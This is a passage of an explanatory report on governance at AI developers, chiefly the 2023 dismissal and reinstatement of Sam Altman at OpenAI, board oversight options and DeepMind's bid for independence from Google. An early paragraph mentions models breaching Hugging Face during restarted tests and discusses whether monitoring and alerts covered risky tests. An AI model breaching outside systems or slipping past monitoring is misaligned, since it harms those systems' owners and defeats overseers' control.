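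The Foundation could easily pay for specialists. Twenty of them, at an assumed $1 million a year each, would cost $20 million, or 2% of the $1 billion it planned in March to spend over the following year. Recruiting them would be harder, since few people have the necessary skills and AI developers pay them very well. OpenAI Group has to supply the Foundation with personnel at no cost, but employees on loan might hesitate to criticise the managers they will return to, so the committee would need to hire its own staff and control their pay. It would also have to protect their access to company records, though each person given access adds some risk of a leak.

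Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed a more formal version in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board, usually through its audit committee. They would check whether the company's safety procedures work in practice, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not, so Anthropic's Nasdaq listing does not oblige it to create one.

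In the spring of 2026, an auditor at OpenAI could have checked whether monitoring covered every risky test and whether alerts reached someone with authority to act. This is a better use of auditors than asking them to spot an attack as it happens, because audits are periodic and the models breached Hugging Face within days of the tests restarting.

Schuett acknowledges that audits create friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious at an AI developer, where good practice changes within months. An ineffective audit could also give directors false confidence.

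Outside assessors have some of the expertise that boards lack. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The assessors' independence will depend partly on who can limit or end their work. If the Safety and Security Committee held that power, executives could not narrow an inquiry without asking the directors first.

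## Removing a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Former directors and executives have since given examples, many under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. Altman denies that he tried to deceive the board.

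### How nine directors became six

The nonprofit began 2023 with nine directors. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left during the year, and the others could not agree on replacements. The six who remained were Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair and OpenAI's president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) and three independent directors. OpenAI (2023) lists the independents as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a security research centre at Georgetown University. None of the three held equity in the company.

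A majority of directors could remove a colleague, so the departures cut the votes needed from five to four. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for Altman's removal, so all four other directors had to agree. Filling one vacancy would not have protected Altman, because four of seven is still a majority. If two new directors had sided with him, his opponents would have had four of eight votes, one short of a majority.

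In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not planned it because it "didn't seem feasible", and he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." A series of departures from the board brought that about, though he could not remember who had left or why.

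### From private complaints to a memo

The independent directors had few ways to find out what was happening inside OpenAI. They depended largely on Altman's reports and their own contacts, according to a summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026). The book draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. Sessions in which employees could talk to directors had lapsed during the pandemic.

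Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Toner a different account from Altman's. She said Altman made different promises to different people, and that one private conversation with him could undo a division of work that executives had struggled to agree on. She gave the example of a dispute over responsibilities between Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a research leader. Murati and Sutskever had settled on a plan and asked Altman to keep to it when he spoke to Pachocki, but when Pachocki went to Altman, Altman told him something else.

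Sutskever also began to confide in the independent directors, which Toner testified was a starting point for the decision (Fortune, 2026). Because two senior executives were making similar complaints, the directors found it harder to dismiss them as one person's grievance.

The directors considered milder steps before removing Altman. In Hao's account, Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing his progress after 12 months. Sutskever thought Altman would meet the goals but the management problems would continue. The directors also discussed taking Brockman off the board.

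An argument about a paper then made the problem more urgent. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a comparison of how AI companies signal their commitment to safety. They wrote that the release of ChatGPT had increased the pressure on competitors, whereas Anthropic had held back Claude. They also credited OpenAI for its safety testing of GPT-4. Altman objected that criticism from a director would harm the company more than criticism from an outsider.

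Sutskever had some sympathy with Altman on this. He testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave. But according to Hao, Altman told him that another director also wanted Toner to go, and when Sutskever checked, that director denied it, saying she had not read the paper and had only advised Altman to talk to Toner. The director must have been McCauley, the only other woman on the board.

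If Toner had left, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have been three of the five remaining directors, enough to remove Altman. If Altman had then secured a friendly replacement, they would have been three of six, no longer a majority. The dispute therefore gave the directors a new reason to distrust him and a reason to act before the board changed again.

One of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots to support his complaints. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which opened with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in an email designed to disappear, and wrote a second memo criticising Brockman. He said in 2025 that the action he had thought appropriate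 was "termination".

Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions "disappear." Hao reports that the independent directors had a similar fear. They neither asked Altman to respond nor consulted OpenAI's partners. On the evening of 16 November they told Murati of the decision by video and asked her to become interim chief executive. She accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to other executives and Microsoft. The next day Altman joined a video meeting from a hotel in Las Vegas, and Sutskever told him he was fired.

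### The grounds and the answers

Toner testified that the directors had "no one single cause" and discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In recorded testimony described by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also spoke of a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

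Toner gave one of the specific examples in a May 2024 interview, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman biographer, gathered others from insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises them. Murati described her own experience in recorded testimony, reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) and *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

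At the trial, Altman answered the charge of dishonesty in general terms. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person," said he was unaware of some of the accusations and partly blamed "misunderstandings" for the conflict with the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The table lists the main grounds for his removal, each with that general answer or a more specific one.

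| Ground | Source | Answer, or point in Altman's favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board had no notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | Toner's interview (Hetzner); Zilis's testimony (Khaleej Times) | OpenAI was putting a new interface on a model it already had |
| Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which surprised directors | Hagey's account | Altman said he did not benefit from it |
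| He told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three GPT-4 features, when it had approved one | Hagey's account; Toner discovered the discrepancy | Altman's general denial of deceit |
| He did not inform directors of a GPT-4 trial in India for which Microsoft lacked the committee's approval | Hagey's account | Microsoft ran the test |
| He wrongly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Murati's testimony (Harrison Dupré) | It is unclear whether the model skipped the review |
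| He told different people different things | Murati's and Sutskever's testimony | "Misunderstandings" |

Not all of these are equally serious. OpenAI built ChatGPT in about two weeks by adding a chat window to its existing GPT-3.5 model, after hearing a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot. An executive could reasonably have thought the launch too minor to bring to the board. But Zilis, who was still a director then, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. The dismissal came a year later, so the launch was at most part of the pattern.

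If Altman gained nothing from owning the Startup Fund, he had no financial conflict to hide. The directors still needed to know who owned a fund with OpenAI's name, because they were responsible for judging whether the company's chief executive had outside interests.

### How good the evidence is

Sworn testimony deserves the most weight, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and the other side's lawyers can question them. Toner's interview had neither safeguard. The books by Hao and Hagey draw on more people than the trial or the deposition, but readers cannot always tell who supplied a claim or whether two sources heard it from the same person. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle who was right.

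The best-supported ground for removing Altman is that he told people different things. Murati testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Both were describing their own conversations with Altman. It is harder to establish whether he was lying, because someone who dislikes conflict may tell each colleague what they want to hear without planning to deceive anybody. Either way, the effect is much the same for a board that relies on the chief executive's reports.

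The claim about the skipped safety review rests on one witness, Murati, who testified that Altman had misreported the lawyers' view. Sutskever's memo contains what appears to be the same complaint, concerning GPT-4 Turbo and a colleague, Jason Kwon, but Sutskever got it from Murati and never spoke to Kwon. He also didn't know whether the model had gone through OpenAI's safety board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed that review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." Murati's testimony is direct evidence of what Altman told her, but Kwon's account would be needed to show that Altman's statement was false.

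Other parts of the memo were even weaker. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check with Lightcap, and Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. A claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer also came only from Murati, and Sutskever did not think to ask Brockman about it.

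Sutskever had named several colleagues in the memo as people who could say more. He did not interview them, and he did not remember discussing the idea with other directors. The independent directors may have made their own enquiries, since Hao reports that they reviewed feedback from several executives. Sutskever has not changed his view of Altman, but he testified that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation."

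The claims about the GPT-4 features and the Indian test come from insiders who spoke to Hagey. Records of the joint committee's decisions and of what Altman told the board could confirm or refute both. The most likely witness for the claim about the features is Toner, who discovered the discrepancy and then voted to dismiss Altman.

The witnesses had interests that could have biased them for or against Altman. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so a sceptical juror might discount what she said about Altman. Murati and Sutskever both run companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever's remaining stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Testifying against its chief executive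 was contrary to his financial interest, which makes his evidence more believable.

### What WilmerHale found

The only investigation with wide access to OpenAI's documents began after the dismissal, when a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and company executives.

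WilmerHale concluded that the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. This is strong evidence against the theory that the directors had discovered a dangerous model or wanted to slow the company down.

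Two of the grounds involve safety committees, but the directors were probably objecting to what Altman had said about the reviews rather than to the models themselves. Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, similarly thought the alleged conduct over GPT-4 Turbo was unacceptable even if the model turned out to be safe. The two concerns are still linked, because directors need reliable reports about safety reviews to tell whether the next model is safe, and McCauley testified that the stakes were "going to get a lot higher."

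WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Yet it also judged that their announcement had accurately described the decision and its reasons, although the directors had referred in it to "a deliberative review process." Both findings can be right only if that phrase meant discussions among the four directors, not an investigation of the facts.

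WilmerHale found that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." OpenAI presented the review as support for its leaders, and the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. The finding is narrower than that, because a board may have good reasons to replace a chief executive even when it isn't required to. OODA Loop (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, the new chair, also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

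OpenAI has not published the full report. The summary leaves open whether Altman misled the directors on any particular occasion, whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped its safety review, and how WilmerHale weighed Murati's screenshots against the accounts of people whom Sutskever had not interviewed. A breakdown in trust could mean that Altman was dishonest, the directors misjudged him, or both.

The people who commissioned the review had a stake in the result. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, oversaw it, and both had joined the board as part of the agreement for Altman's return. A finding that Altman had repeatedly lied would have put that agreement in question. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either man but felt too far removed from the investigation to vouch for it. Publishing the report, with employees' names removed where necessary, would let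 others judge the investigation for themselves.

### Secrecy before the vote and silence after it

No general rule of Delaware law required the directors to keep their plans or reasons secret, to give Altman a hearing, or to explain their decision to employees and investors. A contract might still have entitled Microsoft to some notice, since at least one of the partnerships the FTC studied included such a right, though the FTC did not say which one.

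The four directors were prudent to keep the plan from Altman until the vote. He needed to win over only one of them to stop it, and he was a skilled negotiator with far more allies inside the company than they had. Warning Microsoft or a wide circle of executives would have carried nearly the same risk.

Secrecy also left the directors with weaker evidence, because any colleague they asked to confirm a claim could have alerted Altman. They accepted this to protect the vote, but they could have struck a better balance by putting a few precise questions to Kwon and Lightcap shortly beforehand, when a leak would have left Altman little time to respond. Each was in a position to confirm or correct a serious accusation. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

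The argument for silence was much weaker after the vote. Altman and Brockman were off the board, and three of the four remaining directors would have had to change their minds to bring Altman back. The directors could then have privately briefed Microsoft and senior executives on two or three documented examples, before or alongside the public announcement.

The directors had reasons to be careful about what they published. A detailed accusation that proved wrong could have led to a defamation claim, and some of the memo's claims were unverified. Murati's screenshots would also have exposed her as a source just as she took over the company. These risks justified choosing examples carefully and limiting who saw them, but not making a public charge of dishonesty without particulars. That charge was damaging enough to alarm employees and investors, who had no way to judge whether it was true.

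The plan also depended too heavily on Murati. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time," and the directors expected her to reassure staff and Microsoft. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay chief executive, and she soon pressed the board for a fuller justification. The directors had apparently taken her complaints about Altman as support for dismissing him.

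In their announcement, the directors predicted "a seamless transition" and wrote that Brockman, whom they had just removed as chair, would stay on as an executive. Sutskever thought OpenAI's employees would not "feel strongly either way."

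## Reversing a removal: how Altman returned and the board was replaced

OpenAI's directors announced Sam Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. In between, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Only the directors could vote on whether Altman stayed, yet three of the four who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

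### From Friday to Tuesday

About two hours after the announcement, Mira Murati, now interim chief executive, read out questions at a company-wide meeting. One employee asked whether a specific event had led to the decision. Ilya Sutskever replied that he could not give details and suggested rereading the announcement, according to 中国企业家杂志, which draws on Karen Hao's book. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had expected to stay, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed that night. Tasha McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telling employees by phone, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice.

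On Saturday, investors led by Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital pressed the directors to change their minds. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the directors had chosen a day earlier to steady the company, was by then discussing how to bring Altman and Brockman back in different roles.

The talks stalled on Sunday because the two sides could not agree on who would control the board afterwards. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad," and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune. On Sunday evening the directors passed over Murati and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

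On Monday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees soon circulated a letter to the board, saying they might resign and join the new laboratory unless the directors appointed two new independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and then all stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to Neuron Makers' *Five Days*, a self-published timeline. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

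Sutskever changed his mind and later voted for Altman's return, as ABC7 News reports, but at least two of Adam D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner also had to agree. The agreement came late on Tuesday.

### The approach to Anthropic

During the weekend, the directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that Toner told the other directors about the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

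Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive," Toner most of all. Toner disputed his account on social media after the transcript came out, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The evidence for who wanted the merger is therefore largely Sutskever's memory of a call nearly two years earlier.

A merger could have made Dario Amodei the head of OpenAI, as Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. It would also have brought in researchers who could continue some of the work if OpenAI's staff left, but it would have given those employees no new reason to stay. Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's technology, and Anthropic's backers already included Google and Amazon, two of Microsoft's main competitors. Sutskever did not know which obstacles Anthropic had raised,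 though the investors' contracts are an obvious possibility.

### Pressure from people without a vote

The board could decide what OpenAI did with its staff, money and computers, but it could not order employees to stay, forbid Microsoft to hire them or make investors buy shares. People who can withhold something a company needs can put pressure on its directors without having the votes to overrule them.

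The employees could do the most damage. If nearly all of them had quit, the directors would have controlled models with hardly anyone left to run or improve them. OpenAI had already seen how damaging a much smaller departure could be. When Anthropic's founders left, about a third of the team that had scaled up GPT-3 went with them, along with most of the developers of the software that trained it. Brockman had to build replacement software, according to Hao, but in 2023 he was leaving too.

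California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft immediately. The signatories had written only that they might resign, so some may have been bluffing. If half of them had stayed, OpenAI would still have lost at least 350 people.

Microsoft removed much of the cost of leaving OpenAI by offering to buy employees' shares, which would normally lose much of their value if staff quit together. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that by the morning after the dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to employ Altman's team and buy the OpenAI equity of anyone who followed him. One of OpenAI's co-founders estimated that this would have cost about $25 billion. Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, more than twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI itself,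 as Atkins (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*.

Microsoft could also have continued much of OpenAI's work. According to Hao, its 2020 licence had given it access to the weights of GPT-3, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nadella said in 2023 that "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

OpenAI, in turn, ran on Microsoft's servers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing them would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed," according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off, and a cutoff would have harmed Microsoft's own products that relied on OpenAI's models.

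Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees," according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reports. The denial is plausible because Microsoft did not need to demand anything. It would keep its partner if the directors took Altman back and could gain most of the staff if they refused.

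The offer seems to have mattered more to the directors than any threat to OpenAI's finances. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The directors had a duty to humanity and none to make money, so they could in principle let OpenAI collapse if they thought that would make AI safer. But if the staff left for Microsoft, they would probably build the same technology there, without a nonprofit board to supervise them.

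Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion valuation in the previous sale. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift*. The proceeds were to go to employees, not OpenAI, so the threat to the sale put pressure on the directors mainly by giving staff another reason to want Altman back. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, according to the chapter.

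The other investors had less leverage. They could refuse to fund later rounds, and some reportedly considered suing. Employees could leave within days, but a lawsuit would have been slow, and it would have been hard to win because the investors had accepted terms that put the mission ahead of their returns.

### The bargain over the board

Altman's supporters still needed the directors, because only the directors could elect their own successors. The directors used that power to negotiate, and the employees did not get everything they had asked for.

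| Person | Before the dismissal | Under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Chief executive, with no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair | President, with no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Director | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Stayed on the board |
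| Bret Taylor | No role | Joined as chair |
| Larry Summers | No role | Joined as a director |

*The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. This became the WilmerHale review. He also returned without a board seat, so for the time being he could not vote on who would supervise him. These were real concessions, given that almost all the staff had offered to follow him out of the company. Their value depended on Taylor and Summers, who would oversee the investigation, and on the new three-member board, which would choose the other directors. D'Angelo was the only member of that board who had taken part in the dismissal.

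Altman was off the board for less than four months. He rejoined it in March 2024, when the review ended, along with Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, joined in June, and Zico Kolter in August. D'Angelo kept his seat throughout, but his share of the votes fell from a third to a ninth as the board grew from three directors to nine.

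Microsoft got an observer on the new board but no vote. Nadella had complained during the crisis that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a larger part in OpenAI's governance, according to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023). But OpenAI planned to give no seats to Microsoft or any other investor, according to *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023).

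Microsoft still had some influence over who joined the board. In November 2023, Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no," according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, did.

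Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion, GeekWire reports. The board could have ignored it, as he said, and the directors may have had their own reasons for each choice. But his account also means that Altman, who was not a director, was discussing with OpenAI's largest investor who should oversee him.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Kolter, a computer scientist who studies the safety of AI models, partly addressed that concern when he joined the board.

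### Why the directors gave way

One explanation is that the directors handled a defensible decision badly. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons and called the episode "amateur city." *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Keach Hagey's account, in which they failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. In *The OpenAI Governance Crisis* (2024), written for an association of company directors, Bonime-Blanc called the result a "humiliating governance meltdown."

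Better preparation might have kept some of the staff on the directors' side. But Microsoft had its subsidiary ready by the next morning, and it would have wanted to keep Altman away from Google whatever the directors said. The share sale would also have been in danger. The directors' mistakes made the revolt faster and larger, but employees and Microsoft already had the power they used against them.

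Many commentators instead blame a governance structure that could not withstand OpenAI's financial backers. Toner's testimony about Microsoft's offer supports this view, because she was one of the directors who had to decide. But Microsoft's money probably would not have been enough on its own. Its job offer worked because hundreds of employees seemed ready to accept it. Investors who could not offer them jobs had much less influence.

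In the account most favourable to Altman, the employees corrected a board that had lost their confidence. They knew the company far better than its part-time directors did. The directors also had a good practical reason to back down, because few boards can run a research laboratory against the wishes of nine-tenths of its staff.

The letter is much weaker evidence that the directors had misjudged Altman. Most signatories had not seen the complaints against him, because the directors had not shared them. Murati, who had supplied many of those complaints, signed first, so signing did not necessarily mean trusting Altman. Some employees may have signed only because they wanted OpenAI to survive.

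Employees also signed the letter by name, so nobody can tell how many would have supported Altman anonymously. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that people in communist Czechoslovakia were afraid they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign a certain declaration. OpenAI's employees faced nothing like a police state, but they could see that their managers had signed and that Altman might soon be back in charge.

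### Amoral drift and the replies to it

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments "amoral drift." They imagine a bidder who plans to make a responsible company more profitable by polluting, and so offers its shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder knows that their own sale will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and sell. Directors who want to keep control expect such a bid and start polluting first. One remedy is to shift power from shareholders to a protected board, much as OpenAI had done.

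*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders but not from its employees and Microsoft. Giving both a share of future profits had made them "superstakeholders", who wanted high profits as shareholders do but could also withhold the labour and computing that OpenAI needed. The chapter acknowledges that its account of the directors' thinking is speculative.

Within weeks of the crisis, Roberto Tallarita had reached a related conclusion in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from it. The first lesson is that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives," according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). The second is that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive.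 OpenAI's structure constrained both groups on paper, but it had no way to counter employees who would leave with the chief executive, the gap that *Amoral Drift* identifies.

But equity may not be needed to explain the revolt. *Amoral Drift* argues that employees on plain salaries prefer a stable company, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it booms. Such employees would have had reason to resist a decision that seemed likely to destroy their employer. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the directors' silence would have given them further reasons. Comparing how much equity each employee held with whether and when they signed would be a good test, but nobody has published that information.

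The same problem affects the chapter's main remedy, which is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. Such shares could discourage staff from cutting corners on a model, but they would probably not have helped the directors in November 2023, because shares tied to safety are also worthless if the company collapses. The chapter itself points out that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers might appear only long after the shares have been paid out.

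A more basic reply follows from Fried and Reiter's warning about directors whom investors cannot replace. According to Governance Intelligence, they believe this risk has received far less attention than drift towards profit, and that it explains why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors what they call a "kill switch" over its trust. On this view, Microsoft and the employees helped OpenAI in 2023 by stopping four directors from wrecking a valuable company.

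Fried and Reiter's argument is persuasive if the directors were wrong about Altman, or if his conduct did not justify endangering the company. It is much less reassuring if a future board has found something serious, because a check that works whenever a decision threatens the company's value will stop good decisions as well as bad ones. Employees and investors would have the same financial reasons to resist, and the directors might again be unable to publish their evidence quickly.

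### Brockman and the staff in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's employees again put pressure on one of its leaders, Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. (A super PAC is an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.) The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman described the donation as personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation.

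On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on policy and politics, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal messages. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

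The evidence for staff influence is good but not conclusive. Brockman mentioned the effect on his colleagues in his explanation, and the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside the company. But the alliance had an interest in claiming a victory, and Brockman had already missed the first-quarter due date for the second payment before he wrote to staff in June.

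Employees had less to lose in the 2026 dispute than in the 2023 revolt, when they were defending their chief executive, their jobs and a share sale, and the directors had to give up their own seats to satisfy them. This time they were objecting to how Brockman spent his own money. He kept his job, the board did not have to vote, and the published reports do not describe a mass threat to resign.

The employees' aims in 2026 also fit poorly with the idea that equity makes staff favour profit. Many of them presumably stood to gain if lighter regulation made OpenAI more valuable, yet some opposed a group they thought was working for lighter regulation. In July a group of employees pledged more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. The pledge was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given to Leading the Future, and it put nobody's shares at serious risk. The episode shows that employees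 will press for caution when they have little to lose, but a board that wanted to halt a profitable model might need their support when they could lose a great deal of money.

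## Leadership and control disputes at DeepMind, Stability AI and Nvidia

OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not keep the staff. Voting power was held differently in disputes at two other AI developers and at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, Stability AI's founder claimed most of the votes at his company, and Nvidia's chief executive had only a small fraction of the votes at Nvidia.

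### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, lost any say as shareholders when they sold. They then spent years asking Google to give up some control through an independent legal structure and an outside board with authority over the most advanced AI DeepMind might build.

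DeepMind's founders proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). A spinout would have put some of DeepMind's shares in other hands. The nonprofit structure would have gone further by tying the laboratory to a purpose instead of an owner. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were researching, according to The Verge Today's summary of Parmy Olson's reporting for the Wall Street Journal.

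Google ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board might catch a careless project, but it is a poor safeguard against Google itself because most of its members would be judging their employer's plans.

The founders' main leverage was that they could leave, because Google had bought the company largely for its people. But Google was covering DeepMind's large losses. If the founders left, they would have lost the laboratory and its technology and needed someone else to fund a new one. Google could also argue that it was entitled to decide how to use what DeepMind produced, because it had bought the company and was still funding it.

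An outside board would have had little power over DeepMind without a change in ownership. DeepMind is an English company, and under Britain's Companies Act 2006 shareholders can remove any director by a simple majority vote. A subsidiary's directors owe their duties to the subsidiary and may refuse an instruction from its owner, but the owner can then replace them with people who will follow it.

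Writing the board's powers into DeepMind's articles, its internal constitution, would not have solved the problem. Shareholders can normally amend the articles with 75% of the votes. A company can "entrench" a rule to make it harder to change, but the Act still lets shareholders override it if they all agree. Google was the only shareholder, so it could have overridden an entrenched rule on its own. A contract between Google and DeepMind would have had the same weakness, since Google could have told DeepMind not to enforce it.

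DeepMind's founders could bind Google only if someone outside the corporate group held a right that Google could not cancel. That right could have come from a special share with the power to elect directors, like the one Anthropic's trust holds, or from a contract that an independent charity could enforce in court. Google had no obligation to grant either.

Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Few outsiders have had such access to a founder of DeepMind, but Hassabis still works for Google and has reason to be tactful about its refusal.

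Hassabis stayed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put him in charge of the combined laboratory. He gained a larger job and more computing power, but Google can remove him. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator, but Google would have had the final say over any AGI that DeepMind built.

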